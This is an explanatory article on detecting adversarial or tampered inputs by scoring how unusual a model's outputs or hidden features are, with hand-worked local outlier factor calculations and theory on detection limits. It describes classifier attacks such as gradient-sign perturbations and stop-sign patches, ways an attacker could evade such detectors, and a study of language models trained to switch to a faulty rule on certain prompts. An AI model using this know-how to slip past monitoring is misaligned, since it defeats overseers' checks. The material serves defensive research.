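# Detecting Adversarial or Tampered Inputs by Scoring How Unusual a Model's Outputs Are

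## How the detectors work, with the local outlier factor computed by hand

Anomaly-based detection protects a trained machine-learning model from manipulated inputs without changing the model. A detector runs beside the model with a record of what it produced on trusted inputs, and measures how far its response to each new input lies from that record. When the response is unusual enough, the detector raises an alarm or keeps the model from answering. The approach combines research on attacks against classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes) with the older statistical study of outliers, which are observations so far from the rest that they suggest a different origin. The detector can flag a legitimate input that is merely rare, and it can miss a manipulated input that produces an ordinary response.

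### What an attacker changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs. In the best-known example, as OpenAI describes it, an attacker adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels it a gibbon. According to slides from the University of Toronto, the classifier had 58% confidence in "panda" before the change and 99% confidence in "gibbon" after it.

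The pattern looks like noise but isn't. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out for each number in the image whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and then moved every number by the same small step in the harmful direction:

change to x = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the right answer, θ the model's parameters and J the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives how fast that error grows as each number in x grows, and the attack uses only its signs. The demonstration used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Such small steps can change the model's answer because they add up. If a unit in the model sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the attack shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01,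 the shift is 7. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) defines an input x′ as an adversarial example of x if the distance between them is small, the model labels x correctly, and the model gives x′ a different label.

Many manipulations do not fit that definition, because the change is large or happens outside the computer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) stuck printed patches on road signs and drove four recent commercial car models past them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches against public models and tested whether the effect would carry over. Two of the patch designs hid a stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs. The other 28 of the 30 combinations of patch,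 sign and car had no effect.

"Tampered input" is the wider term for anything that someone has manipulated to mislead a model, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. It also covers false camera, laser or radar readings, as well as confusing lane markings, which SecurityWeek cites as an example from the US standards institute NIST. Poisoned training examples are also tampered inputs, although they harm the model before it is in use.

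### The procedure

Whatever the model, a detector of this kind goes through the same steps.

1. Run trusted inputs through the model. Devos and colleagues take training examples and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Store what the model produces for each one. This is the reference set.
3. Choose a threshold, preferably with the help of further trusted inputs that are not in the reference set.
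4. When a new input arrives, run it through the model and compute an anomaly score, a number that says how unlike the reference set the result is.
5. If the score exceeds the threshold, flag the input. The model can then abstain, or a person can get an alert.

Devos and colleagues compare a new input only with stored examples of the class that the model has just predicted. This refinement matters because a doctored panda that the model labels "gibbon" might not stand out among stored pandas. It has to resemble the stored gibbons to escape detection.

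The steps are not specific to images. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which they had trained to switch from their best answer to a faulty rule of thumb on certain prompts. To detect those prompts, they ran trusted prompts through each model, saved the numbers each internal layer produced, and scored new prompts by how far the corresponding numbers lay from the saved ones. The steps are the same even though no attacker was involved.

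### What goes into the reference set

A neural classifier ends by giving each class a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Of the quantities a detector could store, only logits and class probabilities are outputs in the strict sense. Probabilities carry less information than logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. A detector that stores only probabilities therefore cannot detect an attack that raises all the logits by the same amount. But probabilities are often all a user gets from a model, so an outsider can build a detector on them. The "typicality" score in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) measures how similar the probabilities for a new input are to the average probabilities for a given set of classes.

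Many detectors for neural networks instead store hidden features, the numbers computed in the intermediate layers. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) gives the argument for this. An adversarial example closely resembles an honest input of its true class, so its features should lie near that class in the early layers. By the last layer they must lie near the wrong class, or the attack would have failed. The features must therefore move from one class to the other somewhere in between, which is not expected of an honest input. This is an expectation about how attacks work, and an attacker who can also manipulate the intermediate features may evade a detector that relies on it.

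Hidden features are also large. The last feature layer of ResNet-101, a common image classifier, has 2,048 numbers per image, while a ten-class classifier has only ten logits.

Tree ensembles have no layers. Each tree puts the input through a series of yes-or-no tests (is this feature below 5?) until it reaches a leaf, which holds a value, and the ensemble adds up the values from all its trees. Devos and colleagues store the list of leaves the input reaches, called the output configuration. The name is slightly misleading because the model's output is the sum, and quite different lists can give similar sums. Like hidden features, the leaves show how the model arrived at its answer.

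The choice has little effect on scoring. Each stored item is a point, and most scores need only a way to measure the distance between two points. For lists of leaves, that distance can be the number of trees in which the two lists differ.

### Why plain distance is not enough

The simplest score is the k-nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the new point to the k-th closest point in the reference set. With k = 2, it is the distance to the second-closest point. The score rests on one assumption, that anomalous points lie further from the others than normal points do, which Irofti, Pătrașcu and Rusu state in their university lecture slides, *Anomaly Detection*.

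That assumption fails when some regions of the data are crowded and others sparse. Model outputs can easily be like this, for example when a classifier responds almost identically to every picture of one class but quite variably to pictures of another. *LOF*, a 2000 database paper by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, gives the standard illustration, a data set with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two strays. One stray sits just outside the tight cluster, at a distance smaller than the ordinary gaps between neighbours in the loose cluster. Any distance threshold low enough to flag that stray also flags every point in the loose cluster.

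The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbors are, rather than using the point's isolation alone. Its inventors had fraud in electronic commerce in mind, and tested the method on ice-hockey and football statistics.

### The local outlier factor, defined

The local outlier factor (LOF) requires four definitions. In them, d(p, o) is the distance between points p and o, and k is the fixed number of neighbours.

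The **k-distance** of p is the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour, not counting p itself. The neighbours of p are all the other points within that distance. If points tie at that distance, p can have more than k neighbours.

**Reachability distance.** The reachability distance of p from o is

reach(p, o) = max{ k-distance(o), d(p, o) }

The reachability distance of p from o is the true distance between them, unless p is closer to o than o's k-distance, in which case the k-distance replaces it. This smooths out accidental differences among points that are close together. Reachability distance is not symmetric, because it always uses the k-distance of the second point, o.

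**Local reachability density.** The density around p is the inverse of its average reachability distance from its neighbours:

lrd(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the neighbours o of p)

Short distances mean high density.

**Local outlier factor.** Finally, LOF divides the density around the neighbours by the density around the point:

LOF(p) = (average of lrd(o) over the neighbours o of p) / lrd(p)

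A value near 1 means that p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that p is much less crowded than they are. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside an evenly spaced cluster score close to 1.

If a point has at least k exact duplicates, its average reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume that no point has this many duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions if one does. Duplicates could be common with a confident classifier, since many trusted inputs may produce probabilities that round to exactly 1 and 0.

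### A worked example

Suppose the model outputs a single number, and its outputs on six trusted inputs are 0, 1, 2, 100, 110 and 120. The first three form a tight group and the last three a loose one. We use k = 2. The model then outputs 6 and 130 on two new inputs.

The densities of the stored points come first, and the detector can compute them once and keep them.

| Stored output | Its two neighbours | k-distance | Reachability distances | Average | lrd |
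|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 110, 120 | 20 | 10, 20 | 15 | 0.0667 |
| 110 | 100, 120 | 10 | 20, 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 110, 100 | 20 | 10, 20 | 15 | 0.0667 |

The row for 1 shows the smoothing. The true distance from 1 to 0 is 1, but 0 has a k-distance of 2, so reach(1, 0) = max{2, 1} = 2. Likewise, reach(1, 2) = 2. Their average is 2, so the density is 1/2.

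The new output is 6. Its two nearest stored points are 2, at distance 4, and 1, at distance 5, so its second-neighbour distance is 5.

- reach(6, 2) = max{2, 4} = 4
- reach(6, 1) = max{1, 5} = 5
- lrd(6) = 1 / 4.5 = 0.222
- average density of the neighbours = (0.667 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.583
- LOF(6) = 0.583 / 0.222 = 2.63

For the new output 130, the nearest stored points are 120, at distance 10, and 110, at distance 20. Its second-neighbour distance is 20.

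- reach(130, 120) = max{20, 10} = 20
- reach(130, 110) = max{10, 20} = 20
- lrd(130) = 1 / 20 = 0.05
- average density of the neighbours = (0.0667 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0583
- LOF(130) = 0.0583 / 0.05 = 1.17

By plain distance, 130 is four times as unusual as 6, but by LOF it is nearly normal and 6 is the input to flag. This is because 130 continues the loose group at that group's spacing of 10, while 6 is 4 away from a group whose members are 1 apart.

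LOF does not depend on scale. The loose group is the tight group stretched tenfold, so a new output of 3, one ordinary step beyond the tight group, would get the same score as 130. An output beyond the loose group would have to be 160 to get the same score as the output 6.

LOF is right to be lenient around the loose group if the model's outputs naturally vary more there, but the calculation can't show whether they do. An attacker may be able to exploit that leniency to hide tampered inputs. The scores also depend on k, the number of neighbours, and two is far fewer than anyone would use outside a hand calculation.

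### Old points and new points

Breunig and colleagues designed LOF to find outliers inside a data set, where every point is scored and can also be a neighbour of the others. A detector instead scores new points against a fixed set of trusted points. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, calls the first task outlier detection and the second novelty detection. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) describes how to adapt LOF to the second task. The detector computes and stores the densities of all the training points. For a new input, it looks for neighbours only among those points, computes the density of the input, and divides as before. The worked example followed this procedure.

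Adding 130 to the reference set gives 120 a close neighbour on its far side. The k-distance of 120 shrinks from 20 to 10, which raises the densities around 110 and 130 from 0.05 to 0.0667. The density around 120 stays at 0.0667, so 130 now has the same density as its two neighbours, and its LOF falls from 1.17 to 1.00. Adding 6 to the set leaves its LOF at 2.63, because 0, 1 and 2 still have one another as nearest neighbours.

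A batch of similar attacks makes the gap far wider. Suppose three manipulated inputs give the outputs 30, 31 and 32. Against the fixed reference set, 31 has reachability distances of 29 and 30 from the tight group, and its LOF is 17.2. If the three are pooled with the trusted outputs, they become each other's nearest neighbours and form a cluster as tight as 0, 1 and 2, so the LOF of 31 drops to 1.33. The guide's general rule is that outlier detection cannot handle anomalies that form a dense cluster, whereas novelty detection can, as long as the cluster lies where the trusted data are sparse. This is a strong reason for a defender to keep the reference set fixed and never add recent outputs to it automatically.

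### Simpler scores

The k-nearest-neighbour distance, given above, is 5 for the output 6 and 20 for the output 130. Two other scores are common alternatives to LOF.

**Mahalanobis distance** summarises the reference set by its centre μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The score of a new point x is

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

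With a single number per input, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. It is quick to compute, and the detector can discard the individual stored points. But it assumes the data form one roughly elliptical cloud. In the example the mean is 55.5 and the standard deviation is 54.8, so an output of 55 scores almost zero, although the nearest trusted output is 45 away. The usual remedy is to estimate a centre and a spread for each class separately and measure the distance to the closest class, as Szyc and colleagues do in their simulations.

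| New output | Second-neighbour distance | LOF | Mahalanobis, one centre | Mahalanobis, closest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2.63 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 55 | 53 | 18.0 | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| 130 | 20 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 2.4 |

With one centre per group, Mahalanobis distance gives the same order as LOF here, so a local comparison does not strictly require LOF. This use of Mahalanobis distance requires knowing the groups in advance, which is reasonable for a classifier because the classes are the groups. It also requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 features. Szyc and colleagues point out that there may be only about 1,000 images per class from which to estimate them.

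**Isolation forest** builds many random trees instead of measuring distances. Each tree repeatedly picks a random feature and cuts the data at a random value between that feature's smallest and largest values, until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. Points far from the rest tend to be isolated after few cuts, so a short average path through the trees marks an anomaly. A figure by the method's inventors, reproduced in slides from the University of Bucharest, shows an ordinary point that takes 12 cuts to isolate and an outlying one that takes 4. Because the cuts always fall within the range of the reference data, the score doesn't depend on how far outside that range a point lies. In the one-number example, 120, 130 and 1,000,000 would all follow the same path in every tree.

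### From a score to a decision

A detector needs a threshold above which a score counts as unusual. For LOF, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* treats every value above 1 as an outlier, but this threshold would flag some normal points. In the worked example, the trusted outputs 1 and 110 each have a LOF of 1.33 when scored against the other trusted outputs. That is higher than the LOF of the new output 130, even though 1 and 110 are each in the exact middle of their group. This is partly because k is so small, but even with many neighbours, normal points have scores on both sides of 1.

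A better method is to set the threshold using trusted data. For example, one could score 1,000 trusted inputs that are not in the reference set and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Ten of the thousand exceed it, so the estimated false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags, is 1%. This estimate is imprecise, because ten out of a thousand is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

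This step should use inputs that are not among the stored points. If a stored point is scored as if it were new, it counts as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and scikit-learn warns that novelty detection gives wrong results on the training points. As a shortcut, the library's contamination parameter sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the stored points is classed as anomalous. The example code in scikit-learn's *Novelty detection with Local Outlier Factor (LOF)* sets it to 0.1 on wholly normal data, so roughly one normal point in ten will be classed as anomalous.

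Setting a threshold from trusted data requires no examples of attacks, but the expected false-alarm rate holds only while future normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues deliberately made this condition hard to meet. They took their trusted prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions and their test prompts from the hardest, so that difficulty alone could raise a score. The threshold also doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch, and it can catch fewer if the attacker knows the detector and aims for a low score.

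*On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* (2018) reports both the detection rate and the false alarm rate of an isolation forest. The forest was trained on 200 legitimate images, each reduced to a few numbers that measure how chaotic it is. In the test, it rejected all 100 adversarial images, but also 33 of the 200 legitimate ones (16.5%). That false alarm rate would make it unusable in most products.

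Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers usually report a figure that does not depend on it. ROC AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose four normal inputs score 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two manipulated ones score 1.3 and 2.6. The input at 2.6 scores higher than all four normal ones and the input at 1.3 scores higher than three of them, so the manipulated input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs and the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUC is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. In this example, a threshold of 1.25 catches both attacks and flags one of the four normal inputs, while a threshold of 1.5 flags no normal inputs but misses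 one attack.

AUC is useful for comparing scores, but it overstates how well a detector works at a low false positive rate, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Szyc and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used LOF to detect pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes. The CIFAR-100 pictures were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data, and no attacker was involved. The AUC was 0.924, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, LOF caught 64% of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

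## What theory says such scores can and cannot detect

### Distance as an estimate of density

Most anomaly scores stand in for a single quantity, the probability density of normal outputs at the new point. The nearest-neighbour scores do so most directly. If r is the distance from a new point x to its k-th nearest neighbour, then the ball of radius r around x holds k of the n points in the reference set. Dividing that share, k/n, by the volume of the ball gives an estimate of the density:

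density at x ≈ k / (n · V(r))

In d dimensions, the volume V(r) is a constant times r^d. One advantage of this estimate is that the ball shrinks where data are crowded and grows where they are sparse, without tuning. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate to pick out inputs that a classifier probably gets wrong.

Only r differs between inputs, so ranking them by k-nearest-neighbour distance is the same as ranking them by estimated density. In the worked example above, where the "ball" is an interval of length 2r, the output 6 has an estimated density of 2/(6 · 10) = 0.033 and the output 130 has 2/(6 · 40) = 0.008. Ranking by Mahalanobis distance is also the same as ranking by density if the data are normally distributed.

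LOF compares densities, but its size is easy to misread. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe a simplified version, which averages the following ratio over the k nearest neighbours o of a new point q:

k-distance(q) / k-distance(o)

In d dimensions, density falls with the d-th power of distance, so this ratio is the d-th root of a ratio of densities. A score of 1.5 means that the neighbours' surroundings are 2.25 times as dense as the point's own in two dimensions, and more than 3,000 times as dense in twenty. Huang and colleagues also test a "dimensionality-aware" variant that corrects for this by raising each ratio to the power of the estimated local dimension.

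### How far LOF can stray from 1

For points deep inside a cluster, Breunig and colleagues proved exact limits. Let R be the largest reachability distance between points of the cluster divided by the smallest. If all of a point's neighbours belong to the cluster, and all of their neighbours do too, then

1/R ≤ LOF ≤ R

Every average reachability distance lies between the smallest and largest reachability distances, so local densities can differ by at most a factor of R, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. If the largest distance is 20% greater than the smallest, LOF stays between 0.83 and 1.2.

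This result limits false alarms, but it helps an attacker just as much. Because the proof uses only the positions of points, a manipulated input whose output lands deep inside the cluster, at the cluster's usual spacing, must also score close to 1.

A more general theorem bounds the LOF of any point. The lower bound is the smallest reachability distance from the point to its neighbours, divided by the largest from those neighbours to theirs. The upper bound is the largest reachability distance from the point to its neighbours, divided by the smallest from those neighbours to theirs. For the output 6 in the worked example, the point's own distances are 4 and 5 and its neighbours' range from 1 to 2, so its LOF must lie between 4/2 = 2 and 5/1 = 5. The actual value was 2.63.

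These limits are more informative when the point's surroundings are even. For a point five times as isolated as its neighbours, with distances that fluctuate by 10% either way, the limits are about 4.1 and 6.1. They widen a lot when the neighbours come from clusters of different density. For that case, Breunig and colleagues give a theorem with tighter limits, which treats each cluster's share of the neighbours separately.

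### Low density is not the same as tampering

A low density means that normal use rarely produces such an output. Whether attacks produce it more often is a separate question, and the answer depends on the attack. The quantity that settles it is the likelihood ratio:

LR(x) = (density of x under attack) / (density of x under normal use)

An output's likelihood ratio is its probability under attack divided by its probability under normal use. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that if a detector flags the inputs with the highest ratios, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more attacks. Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio therefore also gives the best possible ROC AUC. If we know how common attacks are, we can also use the ratio to calculate the probability that an input is an attack. For example,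 if 1% of inputs are attacks and an output is ten times as likely under attack as under normal use, that probability is about 9%.

Defenders seldom know the top half of the fraction, which depends on what attacks will look like. Zhang and Wischik trace the usual solution to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, who proposed treating the unknown density of attacks as constant. The ratio then depends only on the normal density, so flagging low-density inputs is the best test if attacks are spread evenly over the whole space. Otherwise, there is no general reason to expect it to be the best.

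*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proves that a threshold on the k-nearest-neighbour distance can give the same decisions as the optimal rule computed from the estimated densities. The proof assumes that outliers are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region of normal data and never occur inside it. This assumption is reasonable when nothing is known about the outliers, but poor when an attacker chooses them, because an attacker has good reason to aim for the dense region.

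A density score can miss attacks that a likelihood ratio test would catch. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), each output is a single number. Outputs from clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacks follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. At a false positive rate of 5%, a density score, which flags both tails, catches about 52% of attacks, while the likelihood ratio test, which flags only high values, catches about 64%. Half of the density score's false positives come from the left tail, where there are almost no attacks.

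Zhang and Wischik use a worse case, in which the unusual inputs also have mean 0 but a much smaller standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, attacks fall close to 0, where the density of normal outputs is highest. The density score then has a ROC AUC of about 0.06, far below guessing, because it rates nearly every attack as more normal than the typical normal output. Flagging outputs that are too close to 0 would give 0.94.

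This happens with real data too. Zhang and Wischik recount an experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a density model on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that it gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs, although its training data contained no house numbers. Their explanation was that the house-number pictures sit "inside" the photographs, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

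Better density estimates don't necessarily improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes an experiment with the density model behind the Mahalanobis score, fitted to the features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the fit was made steadily worse by replacing the measured covariances with a trivial one, detection of out-of-distribution images improved at every step.

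*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) emphasises that density also depends on the scale used to measure the outputs. Suppose that on normal inputs the difference between a two-class model's logits is spread evenly from −5 to 5. Measured in logits, the density is 0.1 throughout, so no output looks unusual. Converting the same outputs to probabilities gives a density of 0.4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 10 at 0.99, so undecided outputs now look rare. The likelihood ratio does not change, because the conversion multiplies both of its densities by the same factor.

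Zhang and Wischik interpret several other scores as likelihood ratios that include a guess about how outliers are distributed. LOF roughly fits this pattern, since it divides the density of a point's surroundings by the density at the point itself. Its guess would be that attacks stay near the normal data but spread out a little more. For small adversarial changes, that guess seems more realistic than an even spread over all of space.

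The defender can use examples of attacks instead of a guess if later attacks resemble those examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra "anything else" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as something else but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

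If an attacker can make the outputs follow the normal distribution exactly, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, and no score computed from those outputs can do better than guessing. Otherwise, the overlap between the two distributions limits how well any such score can do. If they share 90% of their probability, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 11% of attacks. Storing data other than the outputs, such as hidden features in which the attack is still visible, might raise that limit.

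### Distances in many dimensions

Hidden features have a problem of their own, which is that there are so many of them. Distances between points become more and more alike as dimensions multiply. For two points chosen at random in a cube with sides of length 1, the figures are:

| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 48% |
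| 20 | 1.81 | 0.24 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 1.9% |

The squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and each term averages 1/6. The sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while its random fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number. The distance is the square root of this sum, so its mean keeps growing as dimensions are added, while its fluctuation stays roughly constant.

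Nearness becomes much less meaningful for a nearest-neighbour score in high dimensions, because the nearest point can be almost as far away as the farthest. Among 1,000 random points in a unit square, the closest to the middle lies about 0.016 away and the farthest about 0.7. In a 1,000-dimensional unit cube, the closest of 1,000 random points is typically about 8.7 from the middle and the farthest about 9.5. Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that, under broad conditions, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. Aggarwal and colleagues showed in 2001 that some distance measures preserve more of the difference between near and far points than others.

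Extra features help detection when an attack disturbs most of them, but can hurt it when the attack disturbs only a few. Suppose one feature out of 1,000 moves from 0.5 to 1.5, far outside its normal range. The typical distance to the stored points rises by only 0.04, a sixth of its standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish from the normal variation in the other 999 features. But if all 1,000 features shift by 0.1, too little to notice in any one of them, the typical distance rises by 0.38, or about 1.6 standard deviations. With only two features, the same small shift would be undetectable.

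In high dimensions, samples can also be rare near the point where their density is highest. Zhang and Wischik cite the known result that samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie in a thin shell around the centre. With 1,000 independent features of standard deviation 1, nearly every normal input lies about 31.6 from the centre. An attack that set every feature to its average would produce a point unlike any normal input, yet with a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Its k-nearest-neighbour distance would also be small, because its neighbours would be about 32 away, whereas normal points are about 45 from one another. Its LOF would be near 1, because the reachability distance replaces the short distances with the neighbours' own k-distances. A detector that flags only high scores would therefore miss this input.

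The usual reply is that real features vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests. The 2,048 features of an image classifier, for example, may rise and fall together so much that the data vary in only a few dozen directions, and distances then behave as they would in a few dozen dimensions. Local intrinsic dimensionality is one measure of this. Huang and colleagues define it by how the number of points within distance r of a given point grows with r. If that number grows like r^m, the local dimension is m, however many features there are. Points along a curved wire have dimension 1 even in a 2,048-dimensional space, because doubling the radius doubles the count.

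Breunig and colleagues gave early evidence that the scores still work in moderate dimensions. They ran LOF on television snapshots, each reduced to a colour histogram of 64 numbers, and found sensible outliers with scores of up to 7. Detection is also easier than full density estimation, which needs enormous amounts of data in high dimensions. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) notes that a detector only has to decide whether a particular point lies in a sparse region. The random cube is therefore a pessimistic model of real features, though how pessimistic has to be measured.

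### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a theorem that applies to any detector, whatever it computes. A detector that withstands every change up to size ε can, in principle, be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to size ε/2.

In the theorem, a model with a detector is robust within distance ε of a normal input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every other input within that distance. The model must accept x because otherwise a detector that rejects everything would count as perfectly robust.

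Tramèr's classifier takes an input x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from an unknown original x, and works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output the model's label.
2. If it rejects, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for a point that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label of that point. If there is none, guess.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds another accepted point first, that point is also within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The detector is robust up to distance ε, so any point it accepts there has the right label.

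Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust up to ε/2 into a detector robust up to ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. If the detector accepts an altered input, the point halfway between it and the original must share the label of both, so the altered input's label is correct. The detector also rejects normal inputs on which the classifier isn't robust.

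The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, the ball can contain 9^3072 images, which is a number with more than 2,900 digits. An optimisation method could search for an accepted point without trying every image, but for a neural network it isn't guaranteed to find one.

The theorem is useful for checking strong claims, though it doesn't make detection impossible or produce a usable classifier. Anyone who claims that a detector is robust at ε is implicitly claiming that a classifier robust at ε/2 exists. Robust classification has a long record of failed and successful attacks, so researchers have a fair idea of what is achievable and can look up whether any known classifier comes close.

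Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. He cautiously estimated each one's robust accuracy by subtracting its reported false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance detector implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 10/255 per colour value, compared with 59% for the best classifier. Another detector implied 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

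Most of these papers had tested only against fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks. But testing against an adaptive attack didn't always help. One paper with such a test claimed that its detector could withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. Changes that large can turn one digit into another. Tramèr left out papers that reported only a ROC AUC, because an AUC alone gives no useful bound.

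The argument's weak point is that the classifier it derives from a detector is inefficient. Unlimited computing time might make much more robust classifiers possible, and a detector that implied one would then be less surprising. Tramèr answers that robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computation. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones. The reduction needs no extra data, so it should not get around that shortage. This evidence is not conclusive, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the breakthrough.

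The theorem covers only worst-case claims, so a detector that catches 90% of one fixed attack doesn't contradict it. The theorem also requires a distance measure under which going from A to B to C is never shorter than going directly from A to C. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't have this property, so the theorem doesn't apply to printed patches on stop signs.

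### Replies and extensions since 2023

A factor of two in size is useful, and some later work studies how best to exploit it. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives a simple example. Suppose a classifier labels every normal input correctly, and each of these inputs lies at least 3ε/4 from the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. A change of size ε can push some of them across. If the model rejects everything within ε/4 of the boundary, it labels every input correctly after a change of up to ε/2. After a larger change of up to ε, it either labels the input correctly or rejects it. The reject option helps most when small changes are common and a rejection after a large change does little harm.

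Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use the reduction to build a defence. The learner sees the unlabelled test inputs, which may have been manipulated, before it settles on a model. If the classes are far enough apart for this alone to handle changes of size ε, adding a reject option can handle 3ε, provided the learner finds a suitable model, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Their practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255, against 66.6% for the best classifier without rejection. The gain looks less impressive under Tramèr's comparison, because classifiers had already reached about 79% for changes half that size.

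*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a paper about copying other people's models, extends the reasoning to out-of-distribution detection. It argues that someone who has labels and can robustly tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones can already classify robustly.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to guarantee detection with less computation than Tramèr's construction, which they consider too demanding to deploy. They use the margin, which is the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. An attack of size ε that changes the label can move the input at most ε past the decision boundary. If the scores never change faster than a known rate L, the margin of the altered input is therefore at most a constant times L·ε. Rejecting every input with a margin at or below that limit catches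 every successful attack of that size, including attacks by someone who knows how the detector works.

These detectors can have a high false positive rate, because many normal inputs also have small margins. For ordinary networks nobody knows a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack in the tests, and the guarantee formally covered 62% to 82% of them. But at ε = 0.5, measured as the overall length of the change, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of normal images. Adversarially training the network reduced that to 32.2%. Each of those rejections is a failure by Tramèr's definition, so the guarantee doesn't imply a breakthrough in classification. The guarantee also depends on how close an input is to the decision boundary, not on how unusual the output is.

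*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that adversarial changes create unavoidable inconsistencies, which a detector can find with quantifiable confidence. If a detector could do this for every change up to some size, with few false alarms, it would also yield a classifier robust to changes half that size, which would be a more important result than the detector itself.

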